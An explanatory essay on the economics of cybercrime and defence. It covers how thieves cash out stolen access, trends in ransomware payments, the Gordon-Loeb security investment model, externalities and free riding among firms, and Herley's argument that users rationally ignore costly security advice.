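Because the bank can take back a transfer, the attacker needs a money mule, a person who receives the stolen money and sends it on by an irreversible method such as Western Union. Many mules don't know that they are helping a thief. When the bank takes back the original transfer, the mule has already sent the money on and so bears the loss. Herley writes that a mule can be used for one or two transfers before payments start to bounce.

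This makes mules scarcer than passwords. A thief with 10,000 bank passwords and 50 mules, each of whom can make two transfers, can rob 100 people, so each customer whose password he holds has a 1% chance of losing money. Another 10,000 passwords would add nothing to his income. Herley thinks the shortage of mules explains reports of criminals selling stolen bank details for a fraction of a penny per dollar in the account, though he calls those reports anecdotal.

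Other kinds of access are worth still less. A thief with somebody's social networking password can write to the victim's friends, pretending to be stranded in London and needing cash, but he has to conduct each conversation himself. Attackers spent several hours getting into the journalist Mat Honan's Twitter and iTunes accounts and then wiped his devices. Honan felt lucky that they had not gone on to his bank. Herley considers this "almost certainly wrong", because they would have had great difficulty making money from the access they had.

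Difficulty in cashing out protects people only from attackers who want money, though. Honan's attackers did not, and they did him a great deal of harm.

### What criminals earned

Direct measurements of criminal income from this period were low. The spam campaign from which Herley took his figures for Carl ran for 26 days. Researchers had infiltrated the network of hijacked computers that sent the emails and redirected the links to an imitation pharmacy, where 28 attempted orders came to $2,731.88. At the going rate of just under $80 per million messages, hiring someone to send the 350 million emails would have cost more than $25,000. The researchers concluded that the campaign probably made financial sense only for the people who ran the network. They had observed about 1.5% of the network and estimated its total pharmacy sales at perhaps $3.5 million a year.

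According to figures Herley collected, criminals paid $100 to $180 per thousand machines to install their own software on computers in developed countries, or 10 to 18 cents for complete control of each one. All the world's spammers together took in tens of millions of dollars a year. In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), Anderson and colleagues estimated that the stranded-traveller fraud earned $10 million a year worldwide and fake antivirus software $97 million. A network responsible for a third of all spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million.

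Anderson and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). By then, about half of all property crime took place online. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but fallen slightly as a share of all payments.

Newspapers and security companies had been quoting losses far above these measured earnings, often from surveys. Losses can exceed criminals' earnings, since a victim may spend more on repairs than the thief takes. But Florêncio and Herley argued in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) that many of the loss estimates were unsound. If a survey of 1,000 people is used to represent 200 million adults, each answer counts for 200,000 people. One respondent who wrongly reports a loss of $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total.

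Errors in surveys of losses don't cancel out, as they roughly do in many other surveys, because nobody can report a loss below zero to offset an exaggerated one. Real losses are also very uneven, so even if everyone answers honestly, the estimate may depend on whether the survey reached one of the few people who lost a fortune. Counts of incidents, such as the official ones for England and Wales, are less distorted because no single answer can add much to the total.

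### Selling victims their own files

Ransomware is the strongest counterexample to the claim that access is hard to turn into money. The criminal encrypts the victim's files and demands payment for the key. Herley mentioned it in one sentence, as a method that "works best against those who do not practice good backup regimes".

A ransomware gang does not need to find a buyer for what it steals. A hospital's appointment records might fetch nothing on a criminal market, but the hospital cannot work without them. The victim also authorizes the payment, so no bank sees a customer's account behaving strangely. If the payment is in cryptocurrency, no bank can reverse it, so the gang does not need money mules.

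The attacker still has to convert the cryptocurrency without being traced by the police, and other criminals sell that service. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports an estimate by the analysis firm Chainalysis that criminals of all kinds laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it.

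Prices for access show how much the victim's willingness to pay matters. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) cites an average price of $439 for access to an organisation's network in early 2026, thousands of times what criminals once paid for a home computer. The average had been $1,427 three years earlier, but fell as automation spread and stolen login details flooded the market. Control of a whole corporate network still cost much more. Criminals made far more from ransoms than from selling access. Chainalysis traced $820 million in ransoms in 2025 and about $14 million in payments to access brokers. These sums are not the revenue and cost of the same attacks, because not every gang buys access.

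### From households to firms

An attack that takes people days of work is profitable only if victims can pay enough to cover that work. If breaking into a network, copying its files and negotiating costs $20,000 per victim, and one victim in four pays, the average ransom paid has to exceed $80,000 for the attacker to profit. Few households would pay that much to recover their photographs, but a manufacturer might lose more than that if its machines stopped for an afternoon.

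Criminals have certainly moved towards organisations, but it is less clear whether they are now concentrating on the largest ones. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* attributes a jump in the median payment to gangs focusing on larger victims. But the Chainalysis report behind that article quotes Corsin Camichel, who tracks gangs' claims, as seeing fewer large intrusions and more attacks on small and medium-sized firms, which the attackers believe pay faster.

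Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes an extortion market that has split into cheap, high-volume attacks on mid-sized companies and expensive, targeted attacks on big ones. Coveware handles extortion cases for victims, so its data cover only its own clients. According to its *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), organisations with 11 to 10,000 employees made up 75.8% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026, and those with more than 10,000 made up 19.2%. Very large firms are a tiny proportion of all firms, so their 19.2% share suggests that some gangs seek them out.

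Law firms are good targets that attackers can identify from outside. A group called Silent Ransom telephoned law firm staff, pretending to be from the IT department, and sometimes sent people into the offices. It stole confidential files and threatened to publish them. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) warns senior partners that several ransomware groups are studying the profile pages on their firms' websites, which list each partner's practice, email address and direct telephone number. Coveware expected the attacks to affect most of the 100 largest American firms. In terms of the base-rate condition, the density of good targets on a published list of rich firms with secrets is very high, so attackers need hardly any other signs to choose well.

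### Fewer victims pay

Chainalysis traced $820 million in ransoms paid in 2025, more than eight times the estimate for fake antivirus software. That was 8% less than the $892 million for 2024, though the company expected the 2025 total to approach or pass $900 million as it identified more payments. The median payment rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025.

Over the same year, the number of victims that gangs claimed rose by 50%. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports Chainalysis's estimates that 78.9% of victims paid in 2022, 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025. Combined with the growth in claims, the last two figures would mean about a third fewer payments in 2025, each about 36% larger on average. But a fall from 63.8% to 28.8% in one year is suspiciously steep. Invented victims lower the apparent payment rate, and Chainalysis itself warns that some claims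 are false. An incident response firm told it that several gangs had reposted old victims or copied other gangs' lists.

Companies that work with victims also report low payment rates, without relying on the gangs' claims. Coveware put the share of its clients who paid at 23% in the third quarter of 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*. It reported a new record low in the second quarter of 2026, followed by a slight rise. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the share among clients of the security firm GuidePoint fell from 50% to just under 21% in a year, but the lower figure represents about six payers out of 29. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) gives a much higher rate, 48%, because it counts only victims whose data the attackers had encrypted.

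A company that pays for a decryption key can see whether its files open, but one that pays a gang to delete stolen files can't check that the gang has done so. When police broke up the LockBit gang in 2024, they found that it had kept data it had been paid to delete. In the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of Coveware's clients paid when attackers had stolen data without encrypting anything.

In five separate campaigns, the gang CL0P obtained a secret flaw in a program that many companies used to store or transfer files, stole data from as many of them as possible before anyone noticed, and demanded payment from each. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates the results of these campaigns from Coveware's own cases.

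| Program attacked | Organisations affected | Estimated share that paid | Payers this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | more than 100 | about 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100 to 150 | about 20% | 20 to 30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | about 2.5% | 50 to 75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | several hundred | none recorded | none recorded |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | hundreds | not given, but among the lowest response so far | unknown |

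Coveware reads this as a steady decline, but the MOVEit theft probably produced more payers than either of the earlier thefts, because a scalable attack can reach enough victims to make up for a low success rate. The Cleo and Oracle thefts are better evidence of a decline. The Cleo data were not very sensitive, which may explain why nobody paid. The Oracle data were often sensitive, and most victims could not work out what CL0P had taken. Those conditions would have favoured the gang in 2021, but most victims still ignored it, so CL0P had broken into hundreds of companies and had very little that they would pay for.

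Ransom payments are a poor guide to the damage attacks cause. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production in several countries and cost the British economy about £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion), three times the total ransoms that Chainalysis traced that year. An attacker who wanted to stop production would have succeeded whether or not anybody paid a ransom.

### Does ransomware refute the theory?

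Criminals took up ransomware because it satisfied the rule that a criminal's average gain must exceed his cost better than stealing passwords did. In Florêncio and Herley's formula for a mass attacker, U = (1 − p) × Σ PᵢGᵢ − C(N), the gain G had been whatever a thief could get past a bank or sell to another criminal. With ransomware, it became whatever the owner would pay to have the files back. The chance p that somebody stops the theft afterwards fell, because nobody can recall the payment. The density of viable targets rose, since any organisation that depends on its computers might pay.

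It does undermine a conclusion Herley drew from the rule. He judged bank passwords to be the best asset that ordinary users had to steal, "and that best is not very good". He treated the difficulty of cashing out as a lasting protection, but it depended on how people could pay one another at the time. A reader in 2012 could have inferred from his condition that an irreversible payment method would lead to more extortion, but not when one would come into wide use or how much money it would bring in.

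The fall in payments is a harder test of the theory, which predicts that if victims stop paying, criminals will give up or find something cheaper or more lucrative to do. Coveware expects some gangs to go back to encrypting files, which would fit the theory. But the number of attacks has not fallen. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, reports that gangs listed 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter so far, and that 42 of the 117 active groups were making their first known claims. The theory can explain this if the cost of attacks has fallen faster than the income from them, as the falling price of access suggests. New gangs might also be overestimating what they will earn, as Herley's optimistic attacker did. Researchers would need to know the gangs' costs as well as their income to tell which explanation is right,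 and cryptocurrency records mainly show income.

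## Why defenders spend less than they could

A firm could nearly always buy more protection, but it may be right not to, because beyond some point another dollar of security prevents less than a dollar of loss. However, a firm counts only its own losses. If a break-in also harms customers, suppliers or strangers, the budget that is best for the firm is too small for society as a whole. People often confuse these claims and assume that any firm that could have prevented a breach should have.

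### The best budget for one firm

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend on security if it considers only its own money. In their model, the firm protects one set of information, such as a list of customers. An attack comes with probability t, and a successful one costs the firm λ, so L = tλ is the firm's expected loss if every attack succeeds. The vulnerability v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security, so its expected loss without further spending is vL.

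If the firm spends z, the chance that an attack succeeds falls to S(z, v). The firm chooses z to maximise

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z.

The part in square brackets is how much the spending lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. Multiplying it by L gives the average loss prevented, and the last term subtracts the amount spent. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers the chance of a successful attack, but by less than the dollar before it, and that no budget makes the information perfectly safe. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

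The best amount to spend, z, depends on the shape of S. "The Economics of Information Security Investment" studies two families of curves, S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1), in which α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys. For both, the best z is never more than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss vL.

Take the simplest case, S = v/(αz + 1), with v = 0.5, L = $1 million and α = 0.00001. The expected loss is $500,000, and the best budget is

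z = (√(αvL) − 1) ÷ α = (√5 − 1) ÷ 0.00001 ≈ $124,000.

That is about 25% of the expected loss. The table compares it with other budgets.

| Spending | Chance that an attack succeeds | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $50,000 | 33% | $333,300 | $383,300 |
| $123,600 | 22% | $223,600 | $347,200 |
| $250,000 | 14% | $142,900 | $392,900 |
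| $400,000 | 10% | $100,000 | $500,000 |

A firm that spent $400,000 would be far safer than one that spent nothing, but no better off financially. Even at the best budget, 22% of attacks succeed, so a breach doesn't prove that the victim spent too little. If only half of such firms were attacked, a firm's chance of a breach would be 11%.

With the same α and L, a firm whose vulnerability is already 10% or less should not spend anything extra, because any further protection would cost more than it would save.

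In the second family of curves, protecting the most vulnerable information can also be a poor investment. With α = 0.00001 and L = $400,000, the best budget is zero if the vulnerability v is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company trying to sell one of its divisions, where so many people know about the sale that watching them all would cost a great deal and prevent few leaks. They advise managers facing such curves to concentrate on moderately vulnerable information. In the first family, however, the best budget keeps rising with vulnerability, so a manager needs to know which kind of curve applies.

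### How far the 37% limit holds

The original paper left open whether the limit applied to every curve that met its conditions. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that it holds for any log-convex curve, meaning that the fraction of the remaining risk removed by each additional dollar never increases. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), Baryshnikov proved the same result independently, and both of the original families are log-convex.

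The proof is short. Let m be the expected loss that remains at the best budget z. At that point another dollar prevents a dollar of loss, which is a fraction 1/m of what remains. Every earlier dollar removed at least as large a fraction, so the original expected loss vL must have been at least m × e^(z/m). It follows that

z ÷ vL ≤ (z/m) × e^(−z/m),

and the right-hand side is never greater than 1/e, the value it takes when z = m. A firm at the limit spends 37% of its original expected loss on security and can still expect to lose another 37%.

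Lelarge also explains why a curve might have this shape. Suppose a firm can buy several independent protections, each of which stops a certain share of the attacks that get past the others. A sensible firm buys the best value first, so later purchases remove a smaller fraction of the risk per dollar.

The limit fails when the last dollars are the most effective. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* considers threats that a firm can remove completely if it spends enough. In his example, S = v(1 − z/b)^k until spending reaches b, which eliminates the risk. With k just above 2, the best budget can approach 50% of the expected loss, and Willemson shows how to adjust the curve to meet all the original conditions. If he drops a condition on the curve's smoothness, k can be close to 1 and the best budget can approach 100%. For example, if every dollar does the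 same amount of good and $450,000 would eliminate an expected loss of $500,000, the firm should spend the full $450,000, or 90% of the expected loss. Willemson credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, though Hausken's departed further from the original model.

The 37% limit thus holds only for certain curves. Willemson saw no reason to think that either original family of curves described how any real firm's risk falls as it spends more, and he called for research into curves that do. The proof also assumes no fixed costs. A firm that must pay a large sum before it gets any protection may have to exceed the limit or, if the sum is too large, buy nothing.

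Gordon and Loeb also excluded catastrophic losses from their model, because a firm facing ruin would pay more than the average loss to avoid it. They treated the chance of attack as fixed, an assumption that *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) relaxes for attacks that arrive in bursts. The original model also leaves out how attackers respond to defences, so it underestimates what a firm gains from spending that deters an opportunistic attacker.

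Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models an attacker who does respond to the defender. The outcome depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's, and each side compares the cost of a unit of effort with the value of winning. If effort costs less relative to that value for the defender, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him away. If it costs relatively less for the attacker, the defender has to make the greatest effort he can and the attacker still keeps going. A defender may therefore need a much larger budget when attacking becomes cheaper, even if his own costs and losses have not changed.

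### When somebody else pays

Suppose a successful attack on the firm in the worked example costs its customers as much as it costs the firm. The combined loss, L, is then $2 million, and the best budget for the firm and its customers together rises to $216,000, which lowers the chance that an attack succeeds to 16%. The firm still spends $124,000 because it bears only its own share of the loss. The larger budget is 22% of the combined expected loss but 43% of the firm's own, so the best budget for society can exceed 37% of the firm's own expected loss.

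The smaller the firm's share of the loss, the more it underspends. If the total loss were again $1 million and customers bore nine-tenths of it, the firm would do best to spend nothing on security.

Anderson gave a real example, cash machine fraud, which he had surveyed in the early 1990s. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to refund the money or prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and epidemics of fraud followed, while American banks suffered much less.

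British banks spent more on security than American banks and still suffered more fraud, although they had less to lose and so, by the formula, should have spent less. Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, suggest that British bank staff grew lazy because they knew that nobody would take a customer's complaint seriously. If so, liability affected how carefully the banks spent their money as well as how much they spent. The comparison covers only a few countries, whose banks may have differed in other ways, but the difference in fraud is hard to explain by a lack of money or technology.

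Hospital directors and insurers choose medical record systems, and they care more about accounts and cost control than about patients' privacy. Laws on digital signatures moved the risk of forgery from the bank that had built the system and relied on the signature to the person who had supposedly signed. Anderson and Moore also cite research showing that many banks used the move online to shift risks they had carried with cheques onto customers.

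Governments can also have mixed motives. Anderson imagined the head of an American intelligence agency whose staff had found a serious flaw in Windows 2000. The agency could report it to Microsoft, which would protect 250 million Americans, or keep it secret and use it to spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. The agency would get credit for its own successes, while its superiors would probably never hear about foreign attacks that used the same flaw.

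The usual remedy in law is to make the party best able to manage a risk pay when things go wrong. Varian's *Managing Online Security Risks* (2000) applied this principle to the flooding of Yahoo and other websites earlier that year. The hijacked computers were on poorly protected university networks. The takeover was a nuisance to the universities, but most of the cost fell on others. Some liability for that damage would have given the universities a stronger reason to secure their networks. Anderson reports a related proposal of Varian's, to charge network operators for attack traffic coming from their networks. The operators could then press their users to install protective software or include it in the subscription. Other economists compared insecure computers to air pollution and proposed tradable credits, like those for carbon.

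### Free riding

People who share a system may protect it too little because each can rely on the others. Varian compared systems whose security depends on everyone's combined effort with systems whose security depends on the least careful participant.

Suppose that 100 firms use the same program, and each would lose $100,000 if it failed. If together they spend x thousand dollars on testing it, the chance of failure is 1 ÷ (1 + x). A firm on its own would spend $9,000, which lowers the chance to 10%. Beyond that point, another dollar of testing would save the firm less than a dollar.

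With 100 firms, the total is still $9,000. Once anyone has spent that much, no single firm gains by adding to it. Together, they would do best to spend $99,000, or $990 each, which would lower the chance of failure to 1%. Each firm would pay $900 more on average and expect to lose $9,000 less.

The work may also fall to the wrong firm. In Varian's model, the firm with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work. A large bank might pay for all the testing even though a small software company could do it more cheaply.

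When a system's reliability depends on its least careful participant, nobody gains by being more careful than that person. Such a system becomes less reliable as more people join, while one that depends on everyone's combined effort becomes more reliable. Anderson and Moore conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer but better programmers, because one careless programmer can introduce a flaw, while every tester may find a different one.

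The right liability rule depends on how the parties' efforts combine. When security depends on their total effort, a court can make the party who could prevent failure most cheaply pay for everyone's losses. This rule fails if security depends instead on whoever makes the least effort, because every party then needs to be careful, and those who expect full compensation have no reason to be. Varian shows that a negligence rule can work in that case, with the court setting a standard of care and any party who falls below it paying for the damage. He also warns that overly generous compensation would encourage people to seek injury, or at least to sue after every failure.

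### When protection depends on the neighbours

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) describes firms that spend less on security because others spend less, unlike free riders, who spend less because others spend more. Its main example is an airline deciding whether to screen its passengers' luggage. Screening stops a bomb that its own passengers check in, but not one in a bag transferred from an airline that does no screening. An office computer faces a similar risk from infected machines on the same network.

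In their numerical example, two neighbouring firms each face a 10% chance of losing 1,000 through their own lack of protection, and a 20% chance that the same loss reaches them from the other firm if it is unprotected. Protection costs 95. If the neighbour is protected, buying protection saves a firm 10% of 1,000, or 100, which is more than the price. If the neighbour is unprotected, it saves only 80, because one time in five the loss would have come from the neighbour anyway. Each firm should therefore invest only if the other does. If neither invests, each has an expected loss of 280, compared with a cost of 95 if both do, but neither can improve its position by acting alone.

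The result depends on a large spillover. At one point Kunreuther and Heal define the 20% as the chance that a dangerous bag is passed on once an airline has accepted it. On that definition, the risk from the neighbour would be only 2% (10% × 20%). Protection would save at least 98, so each firm would buy it whatever the other did.

If the spillover is large enough, persuading some firms to invest can make investing worthwhile for the rest. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that regulation, taxes or an industry association could get enough firms to start. Lelarge extended the analysis to large networks in which each participant knows only its own weaknesses and some overall statistics. Participants in his model always invest less than would be best for the network. One participant's investment can strengthen or weaken another's reason to invest, depending on how well protection works.

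New security technology faces the same difficulty if it is useful only once many others have adopted it. Anderson and Moore wrote in 2008 that there were more secure versions of the systems that look up internet addresses and route traffic, but each network had reason to wait for others to adopt them first. SSH and IPsec, which encrypt connections between computers, had spread more easily because a company could benefit from using them internally, whatever other companies did.

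### Buyers who cannot tell good security from bad

Firms also depend on software they buy, and even a careful buyer may be unable to get a secure product. Anderson explains this with economist George Akerlof's theory of the used-car market. Suppose a town has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think they have an even chance of getting a good car will pay $2,000, but no owner of a good car will sell at that price. Buyers notice that only bad cars are on offer, and the price falls to $1,000.

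The market for security software can fail in the same way as the used-car market. A customer who can't tell whether a $20 antivirus program is better than a $10 one might as well buy the cheaper one, so the maker of the better program can't recover what it spent on quality. Anderson and Moore think the software market is sometimes worse, because even the seller doesn't know how secure the product is.

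Sellers also have reasons to put security off. The more people use an operating system, the more programs other companies write for it, and the more useful it becomes, so the first product to gain a large following may take most of the market. Strict security delays the launch and complicates the work of outside programmers, whose support the seller needs. Anderson called it "perfectly rational behaviour" to ship a product on Tuesday and get it right by version 3. Once a seller dominates the market, it may add security, but often of a kind that makes it harder for customers to leave.

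Independent testing should help, but the result can depend on who pays the tester. Under the Orange Book, an older American scheme, the government evaluated products it intended to rely on. Under its successor, the Common Criteria, the seller paid a commercial laboratory and could choose the one that would ask the fewest questions. This arrangement had not proved satisfactory in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases Anderson had worked on. A certificate could even harm the user. Someone accused of signing a document when her digital signature had been forged might need the product's technical records to defend herself, and a court might be less willing to order their release if the product had been certified.

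Researchers have looked for prices that would reveal how secure a product is. If a company offers a reward for each flaw and nobody claims it, buyers learn something about how hard flaws are to find. The Mozilla Foundation was offering $500 for critical flaws in its Firefox browser when Anderson and Moore wrote. Insurers could also inspect a firm's systems and charge more for poor security, which would give the firm a reason to improve. But the market for such insurance was still underdeveloped in 2008, partly because thousands of firms use the same programs. A single worm could produce claims from all of them at once, which rarely happens with burglary.

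Publicity seems to have had some effect. Anderson and Moore cite research by Arora and colleagues, who found that sellers fixed publicly disclosed flaws more quickly. Attacks rose at first, but the number of reported flaws fell over time.

### Do firms spend too little?

These arguments predict that firms will often spend less than would be best for society, but they do not show how much less, and common evidence for the shortfall is weak. Gordon and Loeb cited a survey as a sign that many firms were investing too little. In it, 91% of respondents had detected a breach within the past year, and those that estimated their losses reported an average of more than $2 million. But in Gordon and Loeb's own model, firms that spend the right amount still suffer breaches. Florêncio and Herley also showed that a few large answers can produce most of the total in this kind of survey.

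A large loss does not by itself show that a company had spent too little on security. Whether Jaguar Land Rover had spent too little before the costly attack on it depends on how likely the attack had seemed, how far extra protection would have reduced that likelihood, and what that protection would have cost. From society's point of view, the answer also depends on how the loss was divided between the company and everyone else.

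Maryland Smith Research's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) describes a later paper by Gordon, Loeb and their colleague Lei Zhou. They still advise firms to generally spend no more than 37% of expected losses, but to keep revising their estimates as AI increases the number and size of attacks. In the worked example, doubling the chance of attack would double L and raise the best budget from $124,000 to $216,000. The remaining expected loss would also rise, from $224,000 to $316,000.

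The announcement refers to "chronic underinvestment in cybersecurity" but does not estimate the shortfall. According to the announcement, firms would spend closer to the right amount for society if they counted the costs to customers, business partners and national security. Some of the obstacles it lists could lead a firm to spend too little even by its own standards. Nobody sees the money saved by preventing an attack, and the finance director often controls the budget while somebody else is responsible for security. Other obstacles could lead a firm to spend either too little or too much, since a firm that cannot reliably estimate its chance of a breach may overestimate it.

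Some firms do waste money on security. Gordon and Loeb point out that security companies and consultants naturally emphasise the largest possible loss, while the expected loss is typically about a tenth of that. A firm that applied the 37% limit to the larger figure could spend several times what protecting its information was worth. Managers may also buy a well-known product they think is mediocre because they are unlikely to be fired for it. Anderson thought some companies bought firewalls for a similar reason, as evidence that they had taken proper care.

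Security spending does not always protect the customer. Anderson describes laser printers that quietly reduced print quality from 1,200 dots per inch to 300 if the toner cartridge did not come from the manufacturer. The printers checked cartridges with the same kind of cryptography that protects bank payments, but the purpose was to sell the manufacturer's cartridges. Strict rules can also use up employees' time, which seldom appears in the security budget.

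An effective defence may only divert the attacker to another target. If an opportunistic thief passes over one firm and robs an equally rich neighbour, the first firm gains but society does not, and the two firms may keep outspending each other to avoid being the easier target. Hidden defences can instead protect people who don't have them. Anderson and Moore cite a study of Lojack, a concealed device for tracing stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, and once enough owners in a city had installed it, car theft fell sharply, including for owners who had not bought one.

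## Why users ignore security advice

Firms spend mostly money on security, while ordinary users spend time and attention learning password rules, checking where links lead and reading warnings. Many users don't bother. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that they are right to refuse, because much of the advice burdens them more than the attacks do. Security experts have often concluded instead that users are lazy or don't understand the danger.

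His argument has three premises. Everyone who follows a piece of advice spends effort on it, often every day. Only a few people suffer the attack in any given year, so most of that effort protects people who would have been fine anyway. And banks absorb most of the money that thieves take, so victims mainly lose the time they spend recovering. If everyone's total effort outweighs the harm to those few, people are better off ignoring the advice.

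Herley accepts that most advice has some benefit and that a strong password is better than a weak one, but he complains that the people who write the advice treat users' time as free. About 180 million adults were online in the United States, so at twice the minimum wage of $7.25, an hour from each of them was worth $2.6 billion. The writers don't bear that cost, which makes it an externality like those among firms, and they demand too much of users' time, much as villagers overgraze a common pasture. One American government list had 51 tips, each leading to at least a page of text. A user whose patience has run out can follow a new tip only by dropping an old one.

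### A budget in seconds

Suppose a fraction p of users fall victim to an attack each year, and each victim loses an amount H. Advice that lowers p by Δp is worth Δp × H a year to the average user, so it does more good than harm only if following it costs less than that. Even perfect advice can't be worth more than p × H.

In Herley's main example, 1% of users each lose 10 hours a year to an attack. Averaged over all users, that is 360 seconds a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes each user longer than a second a day would waste more time than the attack, even if it worked every time.

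The limit rises in proportion to the number of victims. If 10% of users lost 10 hours each a year, perfect advice would be worth about ten seconds a day per user.

| Share of users who fall victim each year | Average time lost per user | Most that perfect advice is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37% (Herley's figure for phishing) | 2.2 minutes a year | 0.36 seconds a day |
| 1% | 6 minutes a year | 1 second a day |
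| 10% | 1 hour a year | 10 seconds a day |

A user who spent a minute a day checking web addresses would give up 365 minutes a year to avoid an average loss of 2.2 minutes. The defence would cost 164 times as much time as phishing itself. (Herley applies the 0.36-second limit to advice that only halves the risk, for which the limit should be 0.18 seconds.)

Daily tasks are the hardest to justify by this calculation. An hour a year is only about ten seconds a day, but it is plenty of time to install a program or change a few passwords.

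The calculation also treats the victim rate as fixed, although that rate already reflects the precautions people take. If everyone dropped those precautions, more attacks would be profitable and the rate could rise sharply. The present level of harm therefore limits the value of extra advice, but not of existing habits. Someone who could not recover from losing her savings may also, like a firm facing ruin, sensibly spend more than the average loss to protect them.

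The premise about banks was sound for the thefts Herley had in mind. American rules limited a customer's liability for an unauthorized transfer to $50 if she reported it within two days, even if she had written her PIN on her card. Wells Fargo and Fidelity promised to refund such losses in full. But these protections cover only transfers the customer did not authorize, and a fraudster may persuade her to send the money herself. Some fraud victims in the British figures also did not get a full refund.

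Herley's phishing calculation does not depend on refunds, however. He estimated American phishing losses at $60 million a year. Even if users had borne all of that, they would have lost an average of 33 cents each, less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage.

### Passwords, web addresses and certificates

Herley applied the argument to three kinds of advice, starting with password rules. A typical user had 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords, so using a separate password for every account would mean remembering about four times as many.

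He thought users got little protection in return for following the rules. Length and special characters help against guessing, but a website that locks an account after a few wrong attempts can stop most guessing even if the password is a six-digit PIN. Changing a password regularly helps only if a thief waits for weeks before using it. A password written on paper in a wallet is exposed only to someone who can get at the wallet. A strong password doesn't protect a user who types it into a fake website or whose computer is recording what she types.

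To put a price on the benefit, Herley divided $8.8 million of fraud at PayPal by its 70 million users. That gave about 13 cents each, or one minute of a user's time a year at the minimum wage. The figure is unreliable, because Herley quotes a fraud rate of 0.41% but calculates with 0.49%, and he applies the rate to PayPal's revenue. If the rate was a share of the payments PayPal handled, the losses were far larger. Two years later, in *A fresh perspective on internet security* (2011), he was more cautious and said it was unclear whether the benefit of strong passwords was greater than their cost.

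His second case was the advice to read web addresses to spot fake sites. At first, users only had to distrust addresses made of numbers. Then criminals registered lookalikes such as "paypa1.com", with a digit in place of a letter, and later used addresses that began with "www.paypal.com" but ended with a domain of their own. To catch these, a user has to know that the end of the domain name shows who controls the site. She also has to know exceptions such as "365online.com", where Bank of Ireland's customers banked, which looks less genuine than many fakes.

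The third case was certificate warnings. A certificate verifies a website's identity, and a browser warns the user if the certificate has expired, names a different site or comes from an issuer the browser doesn't trust. Herley found no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anyone from harm. Phishing sites rarely used certificates, because an invalid one would trigger a warning and having none would not. He concluded that, to a good approximation, 100% of the warnings users saw were false alarms. But he had no count of real attacks, so the 100% figure is based partly on a lack of evidence that they occurred.

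### When passwords leak

The case for unique passwords has changed most since 2009. Herley thought reuse was a minor danger because he expected passwords to leak only through phishing or a dishonest employee. Since then, thieves have copied the password databases of hundreds of websites, and billions of stolen logins circulate among criminals. In an attack called credential stuffing, a program tries these logins on other sites. The attack is easy to carry out on a large scale because the attacker doesn't have to guess any passwords.

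Google released a browser extension that warned people when they logged in with a username and password from a known leak. *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, 2019) reports the results for nearly 670,000 users over one month. Of 21 million logins, 1.5% used leaked details, which produced about one warning for every two users. The share was 3.6% to 6.3% on video streaming and adult sites but 0.2% to 0.3% on financial and government sites. People may have taken more care where they had more to lose, though stricter password rules on those sites could also explain the difference. Cloudflare's *Password reuse is rampant* reports that nearly half of the user logins it observed were compromised, a far higher share, but neither figure measures how many people were harmed.

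In *A Two-Decade Retrospective Analysis of a University's Vulnerability to Attacks*, Nisenoff, Golla and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring harm. They searched for the University of Chicago's usernames in more than 450 leaks from individual websites and 12 large collections. They then compared the passwords they found, and small variations on them, with the university's records of every password its members had used since 2002. They guessed a password for 32% of the accounts whose university email address appeared in a leak. About half of the affected accounts were still vulnerable five years after a leak became public.

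Most of the logins they guessed nevertheless showed no sign of misuse. Attackers who did get in seem to have done little work. Passwords that matched a leak exactly were nearly four times as likely to have been exploited as those that needed a small change, such as an added exclamation mark. The security office could have missed some break-ins, but the pattern fits criminals who stop at the easiest method.

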